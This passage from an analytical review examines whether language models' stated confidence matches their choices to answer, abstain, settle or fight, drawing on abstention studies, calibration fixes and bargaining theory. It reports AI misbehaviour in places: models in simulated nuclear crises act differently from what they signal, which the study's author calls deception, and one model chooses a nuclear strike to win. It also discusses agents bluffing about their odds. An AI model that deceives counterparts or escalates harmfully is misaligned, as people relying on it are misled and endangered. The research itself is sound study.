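The models' age can't explain all of the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found that its confidence predicted when it would abstain. The studies' different scoring methods may explain some of it. Kumaran and colleagues fit a cut-off to the choices, so a model with a badly placed cut-off could still show a clear relationship between confidence and abstaining. Pal and colleagues set the correct cut-off at the market price and counted how often the model's choices matched it. If GPT-4o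 favoured one side in most bets, a fitted curve might have shown a consistent bias that the count recorded only as failure. Without such a curve for the bets, the conflict is only partly resolved.

The contract experiment looks more favourable than RiskEval because the two studies made different assumptions about utility. Barkan and colleagues fitted each model's attitude to risk to its choices, while Wang and colleagues judged every model by a risk-neutral standard. Allowing for risk aversion would not improve the RiskEval models' results, however, because they already took too much risk. The instructions may better explain the direction of the errors, since the contract prompt told models to decline when they weren't confident and the RiskEval prompts asked for a best answer.

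*Beyond Belief* fits less well with a simple trend towards consistency. Gemini-3.6-Flash, a recent model, acted on 27% of the notices it had rated as not credible. The prompt included a user asking the model to go ahead, which Smolin and Wilder's prompts did not. A model that follows its beliefs when asked for a judgement may still act against them when someone asks it to carry out a task.

The largest conflict is still between RiskEval and Smolin and Wilder's study. Their designs differ in too many ways to identify the cause. RiskEval tests beliefs about the model's own answers, and its high-penalty thresholds start at 91%. Smolin and Wilder's study tests beliefs about outside events, with thresholds that stop at 33%. Testing GPT-5.6 Terra on its own answers, with thresholds from 5% to 99%, would show whether the better results come from a stronger model or an easier kind of decision.

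## Why do stated confidence and choice come apart, and what brings them closer?

A model that states 70% confidence but answers when the threshold for answering is 80% could be doing so for several reasons. The number and the choice may come from different signals inside the network. The number may reflect how committed the model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Training may have taught the model to answer even when it is unsure. Or the model may have a usable number but fail to compare it with the threshold. More than one of these can be true of the same model, and they need different fixes.

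### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence better predicts its later choice or whether its answer is correct. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence, without knowing that a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, which would send "I don't know".

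Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B worked without long reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and the same Qwen model in its reasoning mode reasoned first and had that reasoning in their input when they chose. The question sets ranged from short factual questions to Humanity's Last Exam.

As in Kumaran and colleagues' earlier study, stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for choice than for correctness. For logit confidence, the average difference was close to zero. The gap for stated confidence was about as large in reasoning models as in the others.

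A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is a perfect estimate of the truth. Suppose a model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and takes every value from 0 to 100% equally often, and the model commits whenever the number is above 50%. The number then predicts the choice without error, so its AUROC for the choice is 1. But an answer marked 70% is still wrong three times in ten, so the number can't predict correctness as well. Right answers have confidence *c* with density 2*c*, and the share of wrong answers below *c* is 2*c* − *c*², so the AUROC for correctness is

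$$\int_0^1 2c\,(2c-c^2)\,dc = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

The gap is 0.17, about the same as Kumaran measured. A model's choice depends on its internal state, which lacks some of the facts that determine whether its answer is correct.

Kumaran recognised this problem and tried to get round it in the four models without long reasoning. He isolated the part of stated confidence that logit confidence could not explain, then tested whether it predicted abstention and correctness. It predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and question set (median AUROC 0.64), but it did not predict correctness (median 0.49). If this part were extra evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both.

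So stated confidence includes something that affects behaviour but has little to do with whether the answer is correct. Kumaran calls it readiness to commit, but it could equally be a mistaken belief that the answer is right, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. For example, if a model is surer of answers that contain a familiar name, familiarity will raise both its stated confidence and its willingness to commit without making the answers more accurate. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

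He also trained a linear probe on Gemma 4's activations from just after it had answered, before it saw the abstention prompt. The probe predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. All the confidence measures combined predicted the choice with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the first probe's, so the activations contained information about the coming decision that was missing from the model's ratings and answer probabilities. This is the study's best evidence that stated confidence and choice depend on partly different signals.

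Stated confidence and the choice to abstain share an internal signal. Kumaran found the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separated high confidence ratings from low ones, removed the part that overlapped with logit confidence, and steered the model along the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made it abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

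These results help explain why stated confidence is often a poor guide to truth, but they are less helpful in explaining why models' choices depart from the confidence they state. A high AUROC for the choice doesn't mean that a model switches between answering and abstaining at the right level of confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice set, the four models without long reasoning abstained on 6% to 83% of questions. The prompts gave no payoffs, so none of those rates is right or wrong.

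### Knowing the wall is there

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on a task where the facts are visible. The model moved one cell at a time through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. The main analysis covers 3,194 moves.

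The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, the key and the door from the model's activations. They inferred how much the model valued each state by finding the values that best explained its moves. Their *belief–action gap* measures how much value the model loses by choosing its move instead of the best move under the decoded belief. This is a form of regret that uses inferred values instead of stated payoffs.

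The gap between belief and action fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise, with the probe finding the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The better agreement therefore didn't come from more precise beliefs about the grid, at least not ones the probe could decode.

The size of that improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predict the model's moves poorly. They predicted 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and 45.2% of new moves made after reasoning. If the values are wrong, a move that looks inconsistent may fit the model's real preferences. The gap may have shrunk partly because the values inferred for moves made after reasoning fitted those moves better.

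The evidence from direct questions is simpler but covers very few cases. In three moves where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly said in a separate query that the way was blocked. The model also rarely changed its preferred move after correcting a factual mistake. Okcu and colleagues stopped its reasoning at many points, each time forcing a move and asking six questions about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases did any of the six answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

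#### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, the model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move that matched the grid.

Adding a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct often changed its forced move. It always did so when the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

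Edits to the activations did much less. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of pairs. These edits may have missed the part of the network that affects the choice, so they don't show that the model's internal picture has no effect on its moves.

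The text edits also don't show that changing a belief changes the action, because a sentence that names the correct move gives the model an instruction rather than information about where the walls are. But they do suggest why reasoning can make a model's choices fit its confidence better, as it did for the larger models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues told to work through the payoffs. If the written steps control the action, a written comparison of confidence with the threshold can affect the choice.

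### When the model is given the probability

If a model chose badly only because it misjudged how likely its answer was to be correct, giving it the right probability would fix its choices. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and a rule to abstain if that probability was below a threshold. It then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

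Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have reversed the choice whenever the stated probability lay between the two. The models had both the probability and the rule available, but they barely responded to the change. They averaged 0.037 on the study's scale, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A model that followed the rule only loosely could still have scored about 0.2.

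The same models were very sensitive to wording. Adding one line that told them to reply with an answer or with "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models had mostly responded to being offered the phrase, which an evaluator who saw only the 91% might mistake for caution about risk.

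Failure to apply the rule is a good explanation for small models that answer without reasoning. It is less convincing for the strongest models, because when the prompt gave the odds, the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested made choices close to those that maximise expected payoff.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute models' habit of answering instead of abstaining to how developers train and test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

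Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and each has a 25% chance of correctly guessing any of the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A leaderboard ranks the guesser first, and training on the same score reinforces guessing. If each wrong answer subtracted 1 point, the guesser would score 40 and the one that abstained would still score 60.

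*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, both of which RiskEval uses with penalties added to the scoring.

The argument fits the RiskEval results well. Under the usual scoring, answering is the best choice whether a model states 51% confidence or 5%, so training doesn't reward the model for basing that choice on its confidence. A model trained this way could become perfectly calibrated and still answer every question after being told that wrong answers will be penalized.

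This argument can't be the whole explanation, because some models are too cautious. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions in Kumaran and colleagues' earlier study, although it too was presumably developed with tests of this kind. The argument also shows only what scoring rewards, which doesn't establish what scoring caused in any particular model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* provides some evidence about training, because it includes open models whose developers published the versions from each training stage. On multiple-choice questions, logit confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.3 percentage points more after the models had learned from preferences between responses than before. That comparison is observational and covers four closely related training recipes.

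Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests state a confidence threshold in their instructions and score answers accordingly. This would remove the reward for blind guessing, but it would not guarantee that models follow the threshold, and the small open models did not.

### Announcing payoffs and asking for humility

The easiest remedy to apply is a better prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined three additions to the prompt: a request for a confidence figure, a statement of the payoffs, and a list of five principles, including telling the truth, treating topics with humility and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. A risk-neutral model with confidence *c* should therefore answer when *c* − (1 − *c*) is above 0.4, or when *c* is above 70%.

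Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess, which let them count the right answers it had held back. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The counts are per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and rounded. The last column shows each prompt's score under the announced payoffs.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per question |
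|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | plain | 45 | 52 | 3 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | plain | 56 | 44 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | plain | 31 | 66 | 4 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 | 0.21 |

The prompt removed far more wrong answers than right ones. For example, GPT-5 mini gave 32 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones. The prompt also did much better than telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure, an instruction that made Llama abstain on 99.8% of questions.

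But a program that abstained every time would earn 0.4 points per question, more than any model in the table. With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered and Gemini on 67.8%. The prompt moved the models in the right direction, but both remained below the 70% accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile under its payoffs.

Removing one part at a time gives some idea of what each contributes. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with every part in place, 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered 25% and held back many more right answers. Asking for a number seems to have made abstention more selective, much as it made some models' concessions more consistent in Pal and colleagues' study.

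The size of the penalty hardly mattered. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the confidence needed to justify answering rose to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of questions and got about 42% of those wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had more effect. The published rates imply that the model then answered about 43% of questions, even though abstaining earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer and no level of confidence could justify answering. The model seems to respond more to the suggestion that abstaining is welcome than to the expected score.

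For two of the three models, keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence worked about as well as letting the model choose which questions to answer under the I-CALM prompt. Zong and colleagues kept the same number of answers under both methods. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the kept answers were wrong when selected by stated confidence, compared with 35.5% under the prompt. The two methods were nearly equal for Gemini, but the prompt did better for Llama (51.5% wrong, compared with 57.1%).

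### Training with a price on errors

If ordinary scoring teaches models to guess, a different reward might teach them to abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rewarding a model for stating accurate probabilities and for abstaining when those probabilities fall below a risk threshold the user sets. The model can also flag individual claims in a longer reply instead of withholding the whole reply. The paper reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way surpassed frontier models at avoiding false claims. This result doesn't establish that the model adjusts correctly to each new threshold, since it could make fewer false claims without doing so.

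Training a single model to adjust its decisions to the penalty for errors has proved hard. The literature review in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a case where reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to that threshold. In another study, a single model trained across many penalties responded only weakly to changes in the penalty, while separate models trained for one penalty each beat a rule applied outside the model when penalties were high. Training that offers abstention as an action can also produce a model that always abstains.

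The study itself trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on correct decisions at two thresholds. The trained model didn't consistently follow thresholds it had not seen, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. Training at four thresholds worked better, and the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. It still failed a test that the study had set in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the rule it had learned from closely enough. That version was trained only once, so it is weak evidence about what more varied training could do.

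Training with a fixed penalty suits a company whose errors always cost the same. But an agent that handles both $20 and $20,000 refunds needs a confidence threshold that changes with the amount, and these experiments give little reason to expect that training at a few penalties will produce one.

### Leaving the decision to software

The remaining remedy is to have software apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues did when they rescored the RiskEval answers. How well this works depends entirely on the quality of the stated confidence.

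*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of that quality, the Behavioral Alignment Score. The score uses the same payoffs as RiskEval, with the penalty written as *t*/(1 − *t*) so that *t* is the decision threshold. The software releases an answer with stated confidence *s* whenever *s* is at least *t*. The score averages the resulting points over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

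A right answer earns its point at every threshold up to *s*, so it contributes *s*. A wrong answer costs something at each of those thresholds, and contributes

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

If a model states confidence *s* and its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows what happens when a model that is right 60% of the time states a higher number.

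| Stated confidence | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | −0.02 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | −0.85 |

In the tests behind the score, models always gave an answer and a confidence number, and abstentions were only calculated afterwards. Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure how a model behaves when it can choose whether to answer.

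Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the models scored from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, they scored from −0.48 (DeepSeek-R1) to −3.86 (GPT-4o mini). Abstaining every time scores 0, so on SimpleQA, software that relied on these models' stated confidence would on average have done worse than software that never released an answer.

The rule doesn't help when confidence is inflated, because wrong answers pass the threshold along with right ones. GPT-4o got 21.4% of the SimpleQA questions right, and its calibration error was 70.5 percentage points, which implies an average stated confidence of about 92% if it was overconfident throughout. Suppose a model had that accuracy and stated 92% confidence in every answer. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, the threshold is 90%, so software following the rule would release every answer and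 lose nearly 7 points per question.

The score is very sensitive to a few errors made with near-certain confidence. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and calibration error on SimpleQA, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with confidence close to 100%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies the score to AI agents, notes that one such failed run can dominate a result. This sensitivity is reasonable for a user who might face any penalty, however large, but it gives too much weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99% for a company whose penalties never exceed 10.

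#### Correcting the number first

Inflated confidence is easier to fix than a badly placed cut-off inside a model. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable. This raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25, though accuracy hardly changed. They also fitted a correction on separate questions with known answers, which lowered stated confidence to match accuracy without changing how the answers ranked by confidence. Llama's calibration error fell from 68.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and its score rose to 0.024.

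A score that close to zero means the rule was abstaining at most thresholds. Llama answered 19.4% of these questions correctly. Ignoring its ratings and assigning 19.4% confidence to every answer would score 0.194 + 0.806 ln(0.806), or about 0.020. The correction stopped the losses, but Llama's corrected confidence was barely more useful than its overall accuracy, because the original ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

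A correction fitted on one kind of question may also fail on another. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* asked models whether their own answers were correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities, and applied a threshold in software. With an adjustment fitted on the same mix of questions, this software rule clearly beat the models' own choices under the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75%. With an adjustment fitted on one trivia set and applied to PopQA, the rule did worse than the models' own choices at 75%. Raising the threshold still necessarily reduced the number of questions answered, but the adjusted probabilities were wrong for PopQA.

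## Can stated odds predict whether AI agents will fight or settle?

A company can have software apply a threshold to its own agent's confidence, but not to an opponent's, so in a dispute it has to predict whether the opponent's agent will settle. The standard model that political scientists use for this kind of prediction, which they developed to explain wars, starts from each side's estimate of its chance of winning.

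### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen when fighting is costly and both sides would have been better off agreeing to the outcome in advance. In his model, two sides, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the prize.

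Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If *x* is A's share in a peaceful split, A prefers the split to fighting when *x* is above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it when *x* is below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The gap between those limits is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so some acceptable split exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two sides with equal chances of winning are dividing $100, and a war would cost each side $20. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

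Now suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A puts its own chance of winning at *p*<sub>A</sub>, and B puts its own at *p*<sub>B</sub>. A wants at least *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will let A have at most 1 − *p*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No split satisfies both when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to

$$p_A + p_B > 1 + c_A + c_B$$

Mutual optimism therefore narrows the range of splits both sides would accept, but it eliminates that range only when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize. In Fearon's example, that limit is 1.4. If both sides were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 of the $100, so no split would satisfy both.

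The final bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models added up to about 1.67 on average. If those bets were honest estimates and the debaters had been dividing a prize, a compromise would typically have been possible only if fighting cost the two sides a combined total of at least two thirds of the prize.

The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely and that neither enjoys risk. Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable splits. Fearon also describes wars that don't arise from disagreement about the odds. A side may fight because it can't trust its opponent to keep to a deal once the opponent grows stronger. Stated odds would not predict such a conflict, even for an agent that acted on them perfectly.

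### Can two rational opponents both be optimistic?

Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so any disagreement must come from private information. But an opponent's willingness to fight is also information, and Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational agents would take it into account and avoid war.

They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. The higher roll wins 1 point and the lower loses 1, but they play only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to play. If Alice rolls a 4 and considers only her own die, she has three chances in six of winning and two of losing, so she agrees. Bob would also agree with a 4 or better. But if he agrees only with those rolls, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should refuse. Bob should refuse with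 a 4 for the same reason, which means that a 5 can now at best tie. Once both also refuse with a 5, they would play only when both had rolled a 6, and they would pay the fee for a certain tie, so rational players never play.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for wars that both sides know are wasteful and that happen only if both stand firm. They also extend it to some agents that reason imperfectly, including those that take certain information at face value.

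Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that these assumptions let either side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the model they prefer, one side makes a final offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war.

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize, and each would lose 0.1 of its value by going to war. One side makes an offer. The other is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only it knows which. A strong side will settle for 0.6 of the prize and a weak one for 0.3. An offer of 0.6 would always be accepted, leaving the side that made it with 0.4. An offer of 0.3 leaves that side with 0.7 if its opponent is weak and accepts, or an average of 0.2 if its opponent is strong and fights. If it thinks strength and weakness are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.45 on average,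 so a rational side makes that offer and sometimes ends up at war.

In general, the low offer is better when the perceived chance of facing a strong opponent is below

$$\frac{p_{\text{strong}}-p_{\text{weak}}}{p_{\text{strong}}-p_{\text{weak}}+c_A+c_B}$$

which is 0.6 in this example. Slantchev and Tarar call the side making the offer optimistic when it is below this level, and they call the other side optimistic when it is strong. In their model, war occurs exactly when both are optimistic. Part of that result comes from the definition, because "optimism" begins at the point where the risky offer starts to pay.

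Here the side making the offer puts its own chance of winning at only 45%, and its strong opponent puts its own at 70%. The two estimates add up to 1.15, below the limit of 1.2, so there are splits that both sides would prefer to war. They fight anyway because one side gambles on a better split. The sum can therefore identify disputes with no acceptable deal, but it misses some disputes that will end in war.

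Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can choose to fight. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as optimism and whether one side can start a war alone.

A language model agent also might not draw the inference that Alice and Bob draw. The models that defended their answers in *CRAwDAD* did not become less confident after hearing criticism. This is some reason to expect that an AI agent would not lower its estimate just because its opponent was ready to fight.

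### What happens when choices follow the odds only loosely

All these arguments depend on the assumption that each side acts on its own estimate. Suppose two companies' AI agents are disputing a payment of $100,000. They can split the money evenly, or either agent can take the case to arbitration, where the winner gets everything and each side pays $10,000 in costs. An agent with a chance *p* of winning can expect $100,000 × *p* − $10,000 from arbitration and $50,000 from the split, so it should fight only if it puts its chance above 60%. If both agents privately state 50%, the bargaining model predicts that they will settle.

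But suppose that each agent's choices follow this response curve:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{fight}) = \text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(0.6)$$

An agent with this curve has the right threshold, 60%, but switches gradually. At a stated 50%, its odds of fighting are 1 to 1.5, a probability of 0.40. Two such agents avoid arbitration only if both settle, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They end up in arbitration the other 64% of the time, even though both should settle at 50%.

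The table compares this with some variations. The "cautious" curve subtracts 1 from the right-hand side, and the "sharp" curve multiplies it by 10.

| Chance of winning each agent states | Response curve | Each agent fights | Conflict, if either can start it | Conflict, if both must choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | gradual | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 70% | gradual | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 50% | gradual, cautious | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
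| 70% | gradual, cautious | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 50% | sharp | 0.02 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| 70% | sharp | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Correcting overconfidence may not stop agents from fighting, because it prevents most conflicts only if their choices closely follow their estimates. Suppose both agents state a 70% chance of winning when their real chances are even. Correcting both estimates to 50% makes conflict rare instead of almost certain between sharp agents, whose choices follow their estimates closely. Between gradual agents, whose choices follow them less closely, it lowers the probability of conflict only from 0.85 to 0.64.

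Caution can make up for inflated estimates. Under the cautious curve, an agent is equally likely to fight or settle when it puts its chances of winning at about 80%, rather than 60%. Two cautious agents that overestimate their chances as 70% end up in conflict slightly less often (0.60) than two well-calibrated agents without this caution (0.64). High cut-offs similarly protected the overconfident models in Barkan and colleagues' contracts. However, an opponent that knows an agent is cautious can offer it less than half and still expect a settlement.

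Raising the cost of a fight deters only agents that respond to the cost. If arbitration cost each side $30,000, the threshold for refusing an even split would rise to 80%. Gradual agents that state 50% would then each fight with a probability of 0.20, and the probability of conflict would fall from 0.64 to 0.36. An agent whose cut-off did not change, as happened in RiskEval when the penalty rose, would still fight with a probability of 0.40. Raising the offer to $70,000 at the original cost would also move the threshold to 80%, but it would not affect an agent that ignored all the stakes.

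These figures hold only if the two agents choose independently. Copies of one model with similar instructions may tend to make the same choice. If they always did, the probability of conflict at a stated 50% would be 0.40, whichever rule applied.

Repeated decisions, however, raise the chance of conflict. Two sharp agents that state 50% have only about a 3% chance of conflict in a single decision. If they made a new, independent decision in each of 20 rounds, they would fight at some point about half the time. A long crisis can therefore be dangerous even when the agents' choices fit the odds almost perfectly.

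### Bluffing is different from a mismatch

An agent can use its stated chance of winning to get a better offer from its opponent. In the payment dispute, an agent that privately puts its chance at 50% should accept anything above $40,000. If it convinces its opponent that its chance is 80%, the opponent will expect it to hold out for $70,000. Fearon doubts that two sides can always settle a disagreement about the odds by discussing it, because each can gain by exaggerating and so has a reason to misrepresent what it knows.

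An agent that tells its opponent it has an 80% chance of winning and then accepts half the money has bluffed, but its choice fits its private estimate. Testing for a mismatch between confidence and choice therefore requires the private estimate, reported where the opponent can't see it. The agent also has to know that the opponent can't see it, or it may bluff in the report too. Rewarding the agent for accurate reports, separately from the result of the dispute, would give it a reason to be honest.

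Slantchev and Tarar note that a signal generally has to create a real risk of war to be informative. A weak side can safely claim to be strong, but it risks war by refusing an offer that only a strong side should refuse. An opponent would therefore learn more from the offers an agent turns down than from the odds it states.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded models' announcements and actions separately in games between two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

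On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next action and rated its confidence in the forecast as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose a signal, which told the opponent what it intended to do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 verbal descriptions ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models these numbers.

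His description of what the models had to report doesn't include a probability of winning. The models rated their confidence about the opponent's next move, and a leader can be sure that its opponent will attack but unsure who will win. The experiment therefore can't test whether the models fought or backed down as their odds of winning implied. It shows how accurate their forecasts were and how often they did what they announced.

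| Model | Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | Actions within 50 points of the signal | Went further than signalled | Did less than signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% | 24% | 26% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Payne interprets the gaps between what the models signaled and what they did as deception. The signals were messages to an opponent, so these gaps don't show that a model acted against its beliefs.

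The 50-point limit also affects how often a model appears to match its signals. The milder options are close together on the scale, so a model that announced a formal protest and then sent troops over the border would count as having matched its signal. Most of the nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Payne reports that Claude matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions but only 27% of its mid-level ones, which he describes as building trust and then exploiting it. If he used the same limit for those figures, the uneven spacing of the scale would explain part of that drop.

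#### Refusing to concede

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. Payne suggests that training may have made the models avoid giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

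The design of the game may also explain much of the refusal to concede. A game could end in surrender but not in an agreed split, and each turn the side that escalated further generally gained territory. The scenarios included warnings that a leader who backed down would lose its allies or its regime. In the bargaining model, a side that gets nothing by settling should fight whenever its expected gain from fighting exceeds its expected losses, even if its chance of winning is low. Refusing to concede under these rules is therefore compatible with a high estimate of the chance of winning, a low one or no clear estimate.

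It can be hard to infer a model's odds of winning from its decision to fight, as one of GPT-5.2's decisions shows. In a scenario where the side holding more territory after 15 turns won everything, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It acknowledged that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but reasoned that the alternative was certain defeat, so it chose a limited strike and won. A model with a 20% chance of winning could have made the same decision as one with an 80% chance, depending on how much weight each gave to avoiding nuclear weapons.

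GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Either way, a response curve fitted to GPT-5.2's choices in the games without a deadline would have poorly predicted its choices in the games with one.

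Opponents made a similar mistake. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won the game.

#### Did nuclear threats deter anyone?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which include threats and displays as well as strikes. For actual nuclear use and anything above it, the rate is 18% in the main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

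These rates resemble the insensitivity to penalties in RiskEval, but they don't establish that the models ignored the cost of war. To measure deterrence, we would need to compare these rates with how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions in similar positions. A threat can also fail because the opponent doesn't believe it, so its expected cost of fighting hasn't risen. An opponent that takes a threat seriously may still do best by matching it if the rules reward the side that escalates further.

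### A test that would answer the question

Earlier experiments included most of what a better test would need. Barkan and colleagues compared models' odds of success with their choices, Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes, and Payne had models face opponents.

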